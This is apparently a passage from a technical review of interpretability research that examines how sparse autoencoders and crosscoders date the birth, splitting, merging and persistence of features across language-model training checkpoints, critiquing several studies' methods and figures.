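Features generally shifted from specific tokens to grammatical categories. New features kept gaining influence after 4 billion tokens, even though accuracy had levelled off, so a behavioural test would have missed these births. The feature for "man" is harder to date because, judged by its effect, it seems to have formed twice.

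OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period. In BLOOM, early features often served one language, such as a detector for main verbs in English. Others were already shared across languages, including one for "boss" that also fired on "jefe" and "chefe". The researchers compared the ten most influential features for number agreement in six languages. The overlap between languages was much greater after 341 billion training tokens than after 55 billion, especially among languages in the Latin script. Most of Hindi's overlap with the others came from features for punctuation and parentheses.

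#### Norm against effect

The same study tested whether decoder norms could have replaced the effect measure. For each of four agreement tasks, the researchers removed the ten most important features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The table shows how well each feature's share of decoder norm and its share of estimated effect predicted the actual damage ratio, measured by rank correlation and averaged over the four tasks.

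| Model | Checkpoints compared (tokens) | Decoder norm | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 million and 1 billion | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion and 4 billion | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia 1B | 4 billion and 286 billion | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion and 4 billion | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo 1B | 4 billion and 33 billion | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo 1B | 33 billion and 3 trillion | 0.797 | 0.932 |

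Decoder norm did worst on the earliest Pythia pair, where its correlation on one task was only 0.316. Norms may therefore be least reliable as a guide to influence when many features are forming. However, the comparison favours the effect measure, because the researchers selected the features by estimated effect and then judged both measures by effect on the same tasks.

### The same question with simpler dictionaries

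#### One dictionary from the end of training

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used a frozen dictionary and dated concepts by when their features fired. They trained an SAE with 512 features on the final checkpoint of Pythia 12B, then applied it to 25 checkpoints, using about 26,000 exam questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro as inputs. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers kept those whose labels had at most one error in a check on ten examples. They then assigned features to nine subjects by how similar the labels were to the subjects' names.

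Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It fell 31.8 points by step 30,000, rose 55.9 points by step 40,000, and exceeded 99% at the end.

These dates are far later than those Ge and colleagues found. Part of the difference may be real, since academic subjects are more complex than plural nouns and the model is a different size. But a frozen dictionary can miss a concept whose direction is still drifting, so the method probably dates many concepts too late.

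The SAE also allows only one active feature per input, so a feature is inactive whenever another is stronger. If the activations shift so that a few features are strongest on most questions, the rest seem to disappear. That might explain the drop at step 30,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features or that training was temporarily less effective. The drop appears at only one checkpoint, and Pythia has nine more saved checkpoints on each side that could be used to check whether it is real. A concept that is active at step 20,000, inactive at 30,000 and active again at 40,000 has two possible birth dates, depending on whether a birth requires the feature to stay active.

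The researchers also report that physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business stayed at zero until about step 10,000. Only one feature in their list, labelled "Logical and Mathematical Concepts", belongs to all five early subjects and to none of the four late ones. If it happened to fire at the start, it alone could have produced the division.

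A comparison between models of different sizes raises a similar doubt. The final 160-million-parameter model activated fewer than 5% of the concepts, and the 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%. Sawmya and colleagues first rotated each model's activations to resemble those of the largest model, so that they could use one dictionary for all sizes. One measure of how well the rotation preserved the relations between inputs was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters. So the jump in concepts may partly reflect better alignment with the dictionary.

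#### A new dictionary at each checkpoint

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese-English model (steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240). Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 32 active per token. They did not match features between checkpoints, so they could compare whole populations of features but could not date the birth of any one feature. They also avoided the false births that retraining an SAE produces.

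They sorted every feature by the language of the texts that activated it most. Early in training, most features were mixed, because they fired on apparently random tokens in both languages. By the middle of training, more features were specific to English or Japanese. The share of mixed features then rose again, but these now fired on text with a common meaning in both languages, such as passages that define a term. A tracker that counted any feature firing in both languages as bilingual would have placed the birth of bilingual features near the start of training.

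The researchers also sorted the first 100 features at each checkpoint by hand. Features for single tokens became more common up to the middle of training, followed by features for concepts. A sample this small can show a broad trend, but not when concept features first appeared. Even if none of the 100 features at a checkpoint represented a concept, up to about 3% of the dictionary, or nearly 1,000 features, could still do so (at 95% confidence).

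### Features in an untrained model

Several of these measurements detect features at step 0, before the model has learned anything. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers already exist at initialisation. Many of these are probably token-level features, which random weights can produce.

The first-firing criterion fails for such features. They can also pass a decoder-norm threshold, and a probe could read the same token from the random activations. The predecessor rule fails because nothing at the first checkpoint has a predecessor, so a tracker must either count every initial feature as a birth or leave it undated.

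Effect is the safest criterion here, provided that it is measured by performance on a task. Removing a feature from an untrained model may change its output slightly, but cannot remove an ability the model lacks. For the other criteria, a researcher can take the same measurement at step 0 and check how far later checkpoints exceed it. If a probe for plural subjects scores 75% on the untrained model and 80% at step 512, there is little evidence that a feature has formed.

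### False births from crosscoders

A crosscoder can also give a shared concept a zero norm at one checkpoint. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found this when they compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). Earlier work had interpreted features with almost no norm in the base model as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Minder and colleagues describe two ways the standard crosscoder penalty can produce such features for concepts the base model already has.

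The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, along the same direction. On a token where the crosscoder feature has strength 1, the part of the loss that depends on its base norm d is:

(0.3 − d)² + λd

This is smallest at d = 0.3 − λ/2, or at zero if that value is negative. With λ = 0.6, the norm is 0 in the base model and 0.7 in the chat model, so a concept that is only weak in the base model appears to be missing from it. Across training checkpoints, the formula implies that a steadily growing feature will have zero norm until its strength exceeds λ/2, so shrinkage delays the apparent birth of features as well as producing false births.

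The second is latent decoupling. If a concept is equally strong in both models, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature or with two separate ones, one for each model. With a decoder norm of 1 for each model and a strength of f, the penalty is f × (1 + 1) = 2f for the shared feature and f + f = 2f for the two separate features. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favour the shared feature. Across training checkpoints, the second solution would look like a death followed by a birth, although the model had not changed.

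To detect these mistakes, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. For a feature with strength f(x) and chat direction d, they find the multiplier β that minimises:

Σₓ ‖β f(x) d − y(x)‖²

To test for shrinkage, the researchers set y(x) to the part of a model's activation that the other features leave unexplained. They compute β for both models and divide the base value by the chat value. In the example above, the ratio is 0.3, so the concept was present in the base model at 30% of its later strength. To test for decoupling, they repeat the calculation with y(x) set to the crosscoder's reconstruction, because another feature may already be supplying the concept there. They count a feature as truly specific to the chat model if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

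The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, and most of them failed this test. The researchers then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features active per input (here, 100). A shared feature uses one of these places instead of the two that separate features would use, so training now favors shared features. Most of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK passed the test. The researchers saw the same contrast in two Llama 3 models.

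They also added features to the base model's activations to see which ones brought its predictions closer to those of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the largest norm difference closed 50% of the gap in the opening tokens of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard penalty, the half with the smaller norm difference did slightly better.

These results undermine the decoder-norm criterion for crosscoders with the standard penalty, and they can also cast doubt on the effect criterion. *Crosscoding Through Time* used that penalty and measured effects by removing crosscoder features. If a feature's direction has shrunk to zero at an early checkpoint, removing it there changes nothing, so its measured effect is zero even if the model already uses the concept. Some of the features with a share of 0.00 at the first checkpoint may therefore have formed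 earlier than the measurements suggest.

Ge and colleagues used a different penalty that is gentler on strong features but still pushes weak ones towards zero. The agreement with their probes is somewhat reassuring because a probe does not depend on the decoder norm. Even so, they found that their crosscoder had split one concept into three features, each of which existed only during its own stretch of training. All three fired on long passages of repeated text. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature for this concept was present at any checkpoint, and the total number of such features grew with the size of the dictionary. A tracker that followed only the last feature would date the concept's birth to when that feature appeared. They found the related features by searching for decoder directions with a cosine above 0.7 at any checkpoint, and a tracker could run the same search before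 reporting a birth.

### Old features in new contexts

Fine-tuning can also make an existing feature fire on inputs that did not activate it before. The main example in *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) is refusal. The researchers found features in base-model SAEs that became active on harmful instructions after fine-tuning. Interventions on these features confirmed that they play a part in the model's refusals. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones.

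The predecessor rule can easily misclassify such a change as a birth. In an invented example, a feature is active on 100 tokens in news reports about bombings before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it is active on those 100 and on 300 more in requests for help with building a bomb. The Jaccard overlap is 100 / 400 = 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.5 the rule records the death of the old feature and the birth of a new one. A rule based on inclusion could record growth instead, because the new feature covers all of the old one's tokens. First firing is also misleading if the researcher tests only harmful requests, because the feature then looks new.

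The effect criterion gives a late date, but the date is meaningful because it marks when the feature began to contribute to refusal. The concept itself formed before it took on this role in the model's behaviour.

Galichin and colleagues support their broader conclusion by showing that SAEs trained on base models reconstruct chat activations about as well as base activations. This suggests that old features account for much of what the chat model represents, but a few important new ones could still be part of the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues found several refusal features that passed their test for being specific to the chat model, but they acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one whose firing pattern has changed. The two studies may therefore be describing the same kind of event, one as reuse and the other as a possible birth.

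### How checkpoint spacing limits a date

Even with a perfect criterion, a birth date is only an interval between two checkpoints. These intervals vary greatly in the four pretraining studies.

| Study | Checkpoints around the main changes | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 | About 14,000 steps |
| *Crosscoding Through Time* (Pythia) | 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens | 282 billion tokens |
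| Sawmya and colleagues | Steps 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 | 10,000 steps |
| Inaba and colleagues | Steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 | About 888,000 steps |

In the study by Ge and colleagues, a feature that first appears in the crosscoder at step 1,000 formed within the previous 488 steps, during which the model trained on about 1 billion tokens. Late in training, the crosscoder can only narrow a feature's birth to a window of about 29 billion tokens.

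Widely spaced checkpoints also make births look sudden. If a feature takes 5,000 steps to form early in Pythia's training, its formation would span several checkpoints and look gradual. Late in training, a feature that takes just as long could form between two of the checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used. Their finding that some features form abruptly is therefore more convincing for early features than for late ones.

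More checkpoints would date a birth more precisely, but a crosscoder's memory and computation grow in proportion to their number. A two-stage search needs less of both. A researcher could first use widely spaced checkpoints to find the interval in which a feature forms, then train probes or a small crosscoder on the saved checkpoints inside it. For Pythia, this would narrow the interval for a late birth from about 14,000 steps to 1,000. To narrow it further, the researcher would have to resume training from the last checkpoint before the birth, using the same data and saving checkpoints more often.

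## Splitting and merging

A model splits a feature when it stops treating two kinds of input alike. Suppose one feature is active early in training on the word "bank" in any context and affects the model's predictions in the same way each time. Later, the model has one feature for river banks and another for investment banks, and the two affect its predictions differently. In a merge, a single feature that covers both kinds of input replaces two features that had different effects.

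A feature can also split because the dictionary changes while the model stays the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "bank" as an example. A small SAE may have one feature for both meanings, and a larger SAE of the same model may have one for each. A tracker that compared the two SAEs would record a split, just as it would if the model had changed.

### Why overlap cannot tell the two apart

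In the invented example below, each activation has two numbers. The word "bank" occurs eight times, four in texts about rivers and four in texts about money.

| | River, checkpoint 1 | Money, checkpoint 1 | River, checkpoint 2 | Money, checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split in the dictionary | (1, 0.3) | (1, −0.3) | (1, 0.3) | (1, −0.3) |
| Split in the model | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.3) | (1, −0.3) |

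Suppose the SAE for checkpoint 1 finds one feature in both cases, with direction (1, 0) and active on all eight tokens. The SAE for checkpoint 2 finds two, along (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), each active on four tokens. The token sets and directions are the same in both cases, so no measure of token overlap or feature direction can tell the cases apart. Only the activations at checkpoint 1 differ. In the top row, those activations already separated the two meanings, and the difference ended up in the SAE's reconstruction error.

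### A rule that can report splits

One-to-one matching cannot detect a split, because it gives each earlier feature at most one successor. If a "bank" feature splits in two, one of the new features may continue the old lineage, but the other counts as a birth. Stecher and colleagues match features this way. They record an event called "differentiation", but it means a single feature has become narrower. The SAE-Track method of Xu and colleagues has the same limitation, because each feature keeps its number.

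Allowing several matches is not enough if each piece resembles the original too little. Suvorikova and colleagues analysed an idealised split in which the pieces keep the original direction and divide its tokens among themselves. The similarity in firing pattern between the original and piece i (without subtracting averages) is then:

similarity = √(mᵢ / m)

Here m is the original feature's total squared strength and mᵢ is the part that falls on the tokens of piece i. For n equal pieces, the value is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two pieces, 0.50 for four and 0.45 for five. With a threshold of 0.5, a feature that split into five equal pieces would seem to die, and the pieces would seem to be five new, unrelated features.

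Containment, the unweighted form of the inclusion measure, avoids this problem. If T_A and T_B are the sets of tokens on which features A and B are active, the containment of B in A is:

C(B, A) = |T_A ∩ T_B| / |T_B|

A many-to-many rule for features could use it as follows, although the thresholds here are only illustrative:

- A later feature B is a piece of an earlier feature A if at least 80% of B's tokens belonged to A, and B covers between 10% and 80% of A's tokens.
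- A has split if it has at least two pieces that together cover at least 80% of its tokens and share few tokens with each other.
- A merge is a split with the order of the checkpoints reversed.

Suppose "bank" was active on 200 tokens. Later, "river bank" is active on 90 tokens, including 85 of the old ones, and "investment bank" is active on 110, including another 100 of the old ones. Their containments are 94% and 91%, and together they cover 185 of the 200 tokens, so this counts as a split under the rule. Their Jaccard overlaps with "bank" are only 0.41 and 0.48, so one-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.5 would record a death and two births.

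A feature active on 80% of all tokens will, by chance, be active on about 80% of the tokens where any unrelated feature is active, so very broad features need an extra condition. Stecher and colleagues link features in different layers only if the pair is active together more than twice as often as chance predicts and the link survives in at least 80% of random resamples of the data. A tracker could use the same conditions.

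### How dictionaries split features

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts one of their examples. One SAE had a single feature for base64, a format that encodes data as text, while a larger SAE of the same model had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

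A split can also occur within one dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE of Gemma 2 2B with separate features for words starting with "l" and "L". To find such cases, they trained probes on only the best SAE feature for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split if an extra feature raised the probe's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03.

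#### Is there a right size?

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight SAEs of one GPT-2 layer, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and linked features in different SAEs if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. A feature could have any number of links.

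Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. A tracker that switched between these two sizes would report hundreds of births even though the model had not changed.

Some features in the larger SAEs were linked to several features in a smaller one, which looks like a merge. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example in which a small SAE has six features, for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has nine, for combinations such as "blue square". The larger SAE then needs only one active feature for each coloured shape instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles and equal strength, the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A tracker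 that matched features by direction could therefore report that "blue" and "square" had merged, while the containment rule would report that each had split in three.

To see whether features have simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE described each direction with about four parts from a list of 2,304. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein had parts for science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, but the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The researchers conclude that no single SAE size is correct and that the size should suit the task. Whether a feature counts as split therefore depends on the level of detail.

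Other evidence suggests that splitting has limits. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested small networks trained on tasks with a known number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising when it was weak.

The type of decomposition may matter too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) counted how often a feature had more than one match in a dictionary of a different size. Multiple matches were common for transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output) and rarer for a method that decomposes the model's weights. However, the weight components had low similarity across sizes in general, so they may just have had fewer matches of any kind.

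#### Feature families

Narrow features can also exist alongside a broad one. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, call such a group a feature family. They trained SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features on embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts, where each embedding is a single vector that summarises one abstract. In a family, the narrower "child" features are often active with their broad "parent" but seldom with each other. For astronomy, children typically occurred with their parent about 11 times as often as with one another in the smallest SAE, and about 7 times in the largest.

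Feature families also depended on the dictionary. From the smallest SAE to the largest, the share of features in a clearly interpretable family fell from 36% to 24% for astronomy but rose from 23% to 41% for computer science. The larger SAEs also allowed more active features per text, so size may not be the only cause. Above all, a tracker should check whether the parent feature persists. If "algebra" appears while "mathematics" continues as before, the change is a birth rather than a split.

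### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also identified feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on some of its examples because a more specific feature fires on them instead. Their main example is the word "short".

Suppose that the direction (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for "short". Most words that start with S have the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). An SAE can represent "short" exactly in two ways:

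- Both features are active, each with strength 1. The total strength is 2, so the penalty is 2λ.
- Only the "short" feature is active. Its direction is now (0.71, 0.71) and its strength is 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ.

Training favours solutions with fewer active features. The "short" feature now also encodes that the word starts with S, so the general feature does not activate on that word. This loses nothing in reconstruction, because "short" always starts with S.

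This happened in an SAE of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A feature for "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly. Removing it affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other feature. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

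*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general explanation. Dictionary learning recovers features reliably when switching one off leaves the possible values of the others unchanged. Nested concepts break this condition. For example, if the feature for "starts with S" is off, the feature for the word "short" must be off too.

Absorption can satisfy the containment rule for a split even if the model is unchanged. Suppose a "starts with S" feature is active on 100 tokens, 30 of which are "short". In the next SAE, it is active on only the other 70, and a "short" feature covers the 30. The two new features together cover all the old tokens and share none. If the first SAE already had a separate "short" feature, the result looks like a split and a merge at once. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of absorption, the absorbing feature receives all the mass of the old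 specific feature and part of the mass of the general one.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They warn that this makes single features unreliable for detecting behaviour such as deception. If a deception feature stopped activating on one kind of lie, researchers could mistake this for a change in how the model conceals things. To check for absorption, a researcher can look for inputs where a probe for the concept responds strongly, the feature is inactive, and another active feature points partly in the probe's direction.

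### An experiment with known features

In artificial data with fixed features, any split or merge must come from the SAE. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated 64-dimensional activations from 256 known features, with an average of four to eight active at a time. In most settings, some or all of the features formed nested pairs, in which one feature was active only when the other was.

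Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, 20 in each of ten settings. Nine settings used dictionaries of 256 features and one used 512. Plascencia counted a true feature as split if at least two of an SAE's learned features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with it. Two true features counted as merged if a learned feature was close to a weighted sum of both but not to either alone.

None of the 200 SAEs contained a merge, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. Splits occurred in 5 of the 20 SAEs with 512 features and in none of the other 180. Plascencia then trained 3,300 SAEs across a wider range of settings with a faster method. These contained no merges either, and splits occurred only with 512 features, in at most 30% of the SAEs in any setting.

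A split in a tracker's output is therefore weak evidence of a change in the model, particularly when the dictionary has more features than the model has concepts. Keeping the dictionary the same size does not fully solve this, because the surplus is probably largest early in training. The splits in this experiment produced near-duplicates rather than narrower concepts, so requiring the resulting features to share few tokens should remove some of these splits.

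The SAEs showed no merges, but a merge seen during tracking might still not be real. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, yet even in the best setting, only 4.6% of true features on average had their own close match. Most learned features did not closely resemble any true feature, and a blend of many features would not count as a merge of two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in simpler artificial data with four features, and its combined direction would meet Plascencia's definition of a merge.

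### Signs of splitting and merging in training

Two studies give some reason to expect models to divide broad concepts as they learn. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) found that as GPT-2 small learned a construction during training, its outputs showed behaviour typical of a whole class of words before behaviour specific to individual words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) similarly argues that models learn to separate verbs from other words before they learn to distinguish tenses.

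These findings could also arise without any feature splitting. In *Geometry of Semantics*, finer categories come from combining more directions, so the direction for verbs can remain while a direction for tense forms. An SAE might then learn separate features for past-tense and present-tense verbs. The tracker would record this as a split in "verb", although the model had kept its verb direction and added one for tense.

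In the smaller of the two Pythia models that Stecher and colleagues studied, the features linked below long-lived ones grew from 31% of active features at step 1,000 to about 62% at the end of training. They describe the additions as more specific patterns within existing features. The broad features survived, so the additions were births, not splits. The linked features may not be subtypes of one concept, since in 99.6% of the 916 links they examined, the two features shared fewer than half of their eight strongest tokens.

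The shift from single words to grammatical categories in *Crosscoding Through Time* suggests merging instead. However, a model can still distinguish the words after a broad feature gains influence and narrower ones lose it.

### Testing whether a split is real

Four tests would help to show that a split happened in the model:

1. **Dictionary size.** Use the same size and training recipe at both checkpoints, then train a wider SAE on the earlier one. If it already contains both successors, the split probably came from the dictionary. Size can affect other measurements too: Chopra found that it changed the share of feature changes after fine-tuning that seemed incidental to the task.
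2. **Seeds.** Most SAEs of the earlier checkpoint should find one feature, and most SAEs of the later checkpoint should find the same two successors. Single SAEs are too variable to show this.
3. **Earlier activations.** At the earlier checkpoint, a probe should separate the two groups of tokens little better than it does in an untrained model. At the later checkpoint, it should do much better.
4. **Separate effects.** The two successors should affect the model's predictions differently.

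Removing each successor in turn is not enough for the fourth test. A "river bank" feature is active only on river tokens, so removing it cannot affect predictions about money, even if later layers treat the two features identically. A better test replaces the "river bank" direction with the "investment bank" direction on the river tokens, at the same strength. If the predictions shift towards finance, later layers distinguish the two. At the earlier checkpoint, a researcher could instead add the average difference between the two groups' activations, which should have little effect if the model did not yet use the distinction.

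A real merge should show the reverse, but probes are less useful there. A model that starts using one feature for "boss" and "jefe" probably still represents the language of the text, so a probe could separate the two words even after the merge. The clearest sign of a merge would be that swapping the old directions no longer changed the model's predictions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a model can merge correlated features itself, in which case an SAE with one feature for both describes the model correctly.

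No published study appears to have shown a split or merge during language model training that passes all four tests. Even for splits between dictionaries, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* examined a reported case and found no study that had established distinct causal roles for the successors. Pythia's public checkpoints would be enough to attempt such a test, but each candidate split or merge would need several SAEs at both checkpoints.

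## Persistence and disappearance

After a feature forms, it may last to the end of training, fade, or disappear and return. To tell these apart, a tracker needs one rule for how long a feature must be present to count as stable and another for how long it must be absent to count as dead.

### How long is long enough?

Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, and concluded that models retain what they learn.

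These percentages are hard to read as lengths of time, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000, in the first 7% of training. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 21 checkpoints (66%). One that forms at step 14,000 and lasts for the remaining 90% of training is present at only 12 (38%).

Scores for communities can penalise late births in the same way. Greene and colleagues rank communities by a score that rewards both long life and steady membership. For a network with l snapshots:

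score = (sum of the Jaccard overlaps between successive states) / (l − 1)

With six snapshots, a community that is present throughout and has an overlap of 0.8 between consecutive snapshots scores 0.8. An equally steady community born at the fourth snapshot scores only 1.6 / 5 = 0.32. A score for features could instead divide by the amount of training left after the feature's birth, so that a late birth would not look like instability.

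### The life-history study

Stecher and colleagues studied persistence in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). At each checkpoint they trained separate SAEs on four layers, and they matched features by firing pattern with a threshold of 0.5. They counted a feature as persistent if its lineage was present at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0.

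The smaller model had 51 persistent features, about 2% of the 2,408 features active in the four layers at the end of training. The larger model had 49, about 1% of its 4,114 active features.

For the smaller model, this seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who found that most features last. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. A crosscoder feature automatically keeps the same number across checkpoints, while features from separate SAEs have to be matched again at each one. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features reappeared under a new random seed when SAEs kept 64 features active per token, and almost none did when they kept 256. If each match succeeded 64% of the time, independently of the others, only 11% of features would be matched five times in a row, even if the model never changed. The true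 share would be higher, since some features reappear much more reliably than others.

The study's figures for how many features last are also inconsistent. In the smaller model, 43% of the features in the top quarter for varied firing at step 1,000 survived to the final checkpoint, compared with 0.6% of those in the bottom quarter. A quarter of the 3,198 features active at step 1,000 is about 800, so roughly 340 of them should have lasted, but only 37 of the persistent features date from that step. An appendix mentions further criteria, including a high containment index, which might explain the gap.

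#### The containment index

The containment index is meant to show which features are broad enough to cover others. Stecher and colleagues link two features in different layers if the broader one covers a large enough share of the narrower one's tokens. They set the required share at each checkpoint so that chance should produce at most ten links.

They use "containment index" both for a ratio of this kind and for the number of features that one feature contains. In the second sense, a feature with an index of at least 10 is a "root" and one with an index of 0 is a "leaf". A feature for sentence openers such as "Although" and "However" has an index of 243.

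A link must also pass a test for chance overlap, but the printed formula divides by an extra firing rate. Two unrelated features, one active on 5% of tokens and the other on 1%, should score about 1 and fail the cut-off of 2, but the printed formula gives them a score of 100. If the code contains the same mistake, only the other conditions filter out chance links.

Roots lasted much longer than leaves, perhaps partly because a feature had to be active on at least 0.5% of tokens to count as alive. At the end of training in the larger model, the median root was active on 4.8% of tokens and the median leaf on 0.9%. That leaf would count as dead after losing less than half of its tokens, while the root would have to lose about 90%.

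#### How fast births fell

Stecher and colleagues report that feature births per step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training. They count a birth once for every token on which the new feature is active, so features active on more tokens count more. The table shows their totals and the rates calculated from them.

| Steps | Births, 160M model | Per step | Births, 410M model | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
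| 0 to 1,000 | 1,288,000 | 1,288 | 1,414,000 | 1,414 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 154,000 | 17 | 287,000 | 32 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 91,000 | 0.7 | 82,000 | 0.6 |

From the first row to the second, the birth rate fell 75-fold in the smaller model and 44-fold in the larger. But the second interval is nine times as long as the first, so the rate would have fallen 9-fold even if both intervals had contained the same number of births. The number of births fell about 8-fold in the smaller model and 5-fold in the larger.

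The fall is probably real, though less steep than it appears from the rates. The last row covers four intervals, which average about 23,000 births each in the smaller model. That figure includes births caused by retraining the SAE, so such births would have to be far more common early in training to explain the first row. The timing within the first 1% of training is unknown because the study skipped the ten checkpoints that Pythia provides between steps 0 and 1,000.

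#### What a stricter rule changes

The researchers also tried stricter definitions of persistence on the smaller model. The last two columns of the table follow from the checkpoint dates.

| Checkpoints required | Persistent features | Present by step 1,000 | Latest possible birth | Earliest confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 51 | 37 (73%) | Step 40,000 | Step 80,000 |
| 5 of 6 | 43 | 37 (86%) | Step 10,000 | Step 120,000 |
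| 6 of 6 | 37 | 37 (100%) | Step 1,000 | Step 143,000 |

Stecher and colleagues take the rising percentages as a sign that the early formation of these features does not depend on the threshold, but the percentages rise only because stricter rules remove later features. The number of early features is 37 in every row. A feature present at all six checkpoints must exist by step 1,000, and even the four-of-six rule excludes every feature born after step 40,000, when 72% of training remains.

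The better evidence that the features formed early is that 37 of the 51 were present at step 1,000, even though the rule allowed them to appear as late as step 40,000. About a third were already weakly active in the untrained model, so some may have started as patterns in the random weights.

### Do persistent features matter more?

To test whether the model depends on its persistent features, the researchers first replaced the activations in the four layers with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured the prediction loss. They then switched off all the persistent features at once, across all four layers, and measured how much the loss rose. For comparison, they did the same with a similar number of non-persistent roots and with a similar number of leaves. The table gives the increase in loss for each group, with 95% intervals.

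| Group removed | 160M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An increase of 0.90 is large enough to reduce the model's probability for the correct next token by a factor of about 2.5 on average. But in the smaller model, the intervals for persistent features and non-persistent roots overlap widely. If the two measurements were independent, the difference of 0.33 would have an interval from about −0.16 to 0.82. The researchers tested all groups on the same text, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but they don't report one.

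The reported ratio of about 91 between the importance of persistent features and that of leaves has no meaningful size, because it divides 0.90 by a number that is indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model the same ratio is about 2.

In the larger model, removing the persistent features did nearly four times as much damage as removing the non-persistent roots, which is clearer evidence that persistence matters. But removing leaves also did more damage than removing non-persistent roots, so containing many other features does not by itself make a feature important. The researchers matched the non-persistent roots to the persistent features by layer, tier and number, but apparently not by how often they fire, and removing a feature that fires more often affects more predictions.

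In the smaller model, nearly all the increase in loss came from removing features with little recognisable meaning. Stecher and colleagues had a language model label the 51 persistent features. Removing the 32 with reasonably clear labels, such as those for discourse markers and word endings, raised the loss by 0.001, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91. Many of these respond to broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, or separators in web pages.

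The researchers argue that their result does not just reflect how the tokenizer divides text, because all 51 features meet the criteria for persistence. But the persistent features with a readable meaning had no measurable effect, so persistence is a poor substitute for measuring a feature's effect when tracking concepts.

They repeated the analysis with other random seeds, and the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%. A similar count does not show that the same features reappeared. For the larger model, they report finding the difference in damage between persistent features and other roots in every repetition, but they give no such result for the smaller one.

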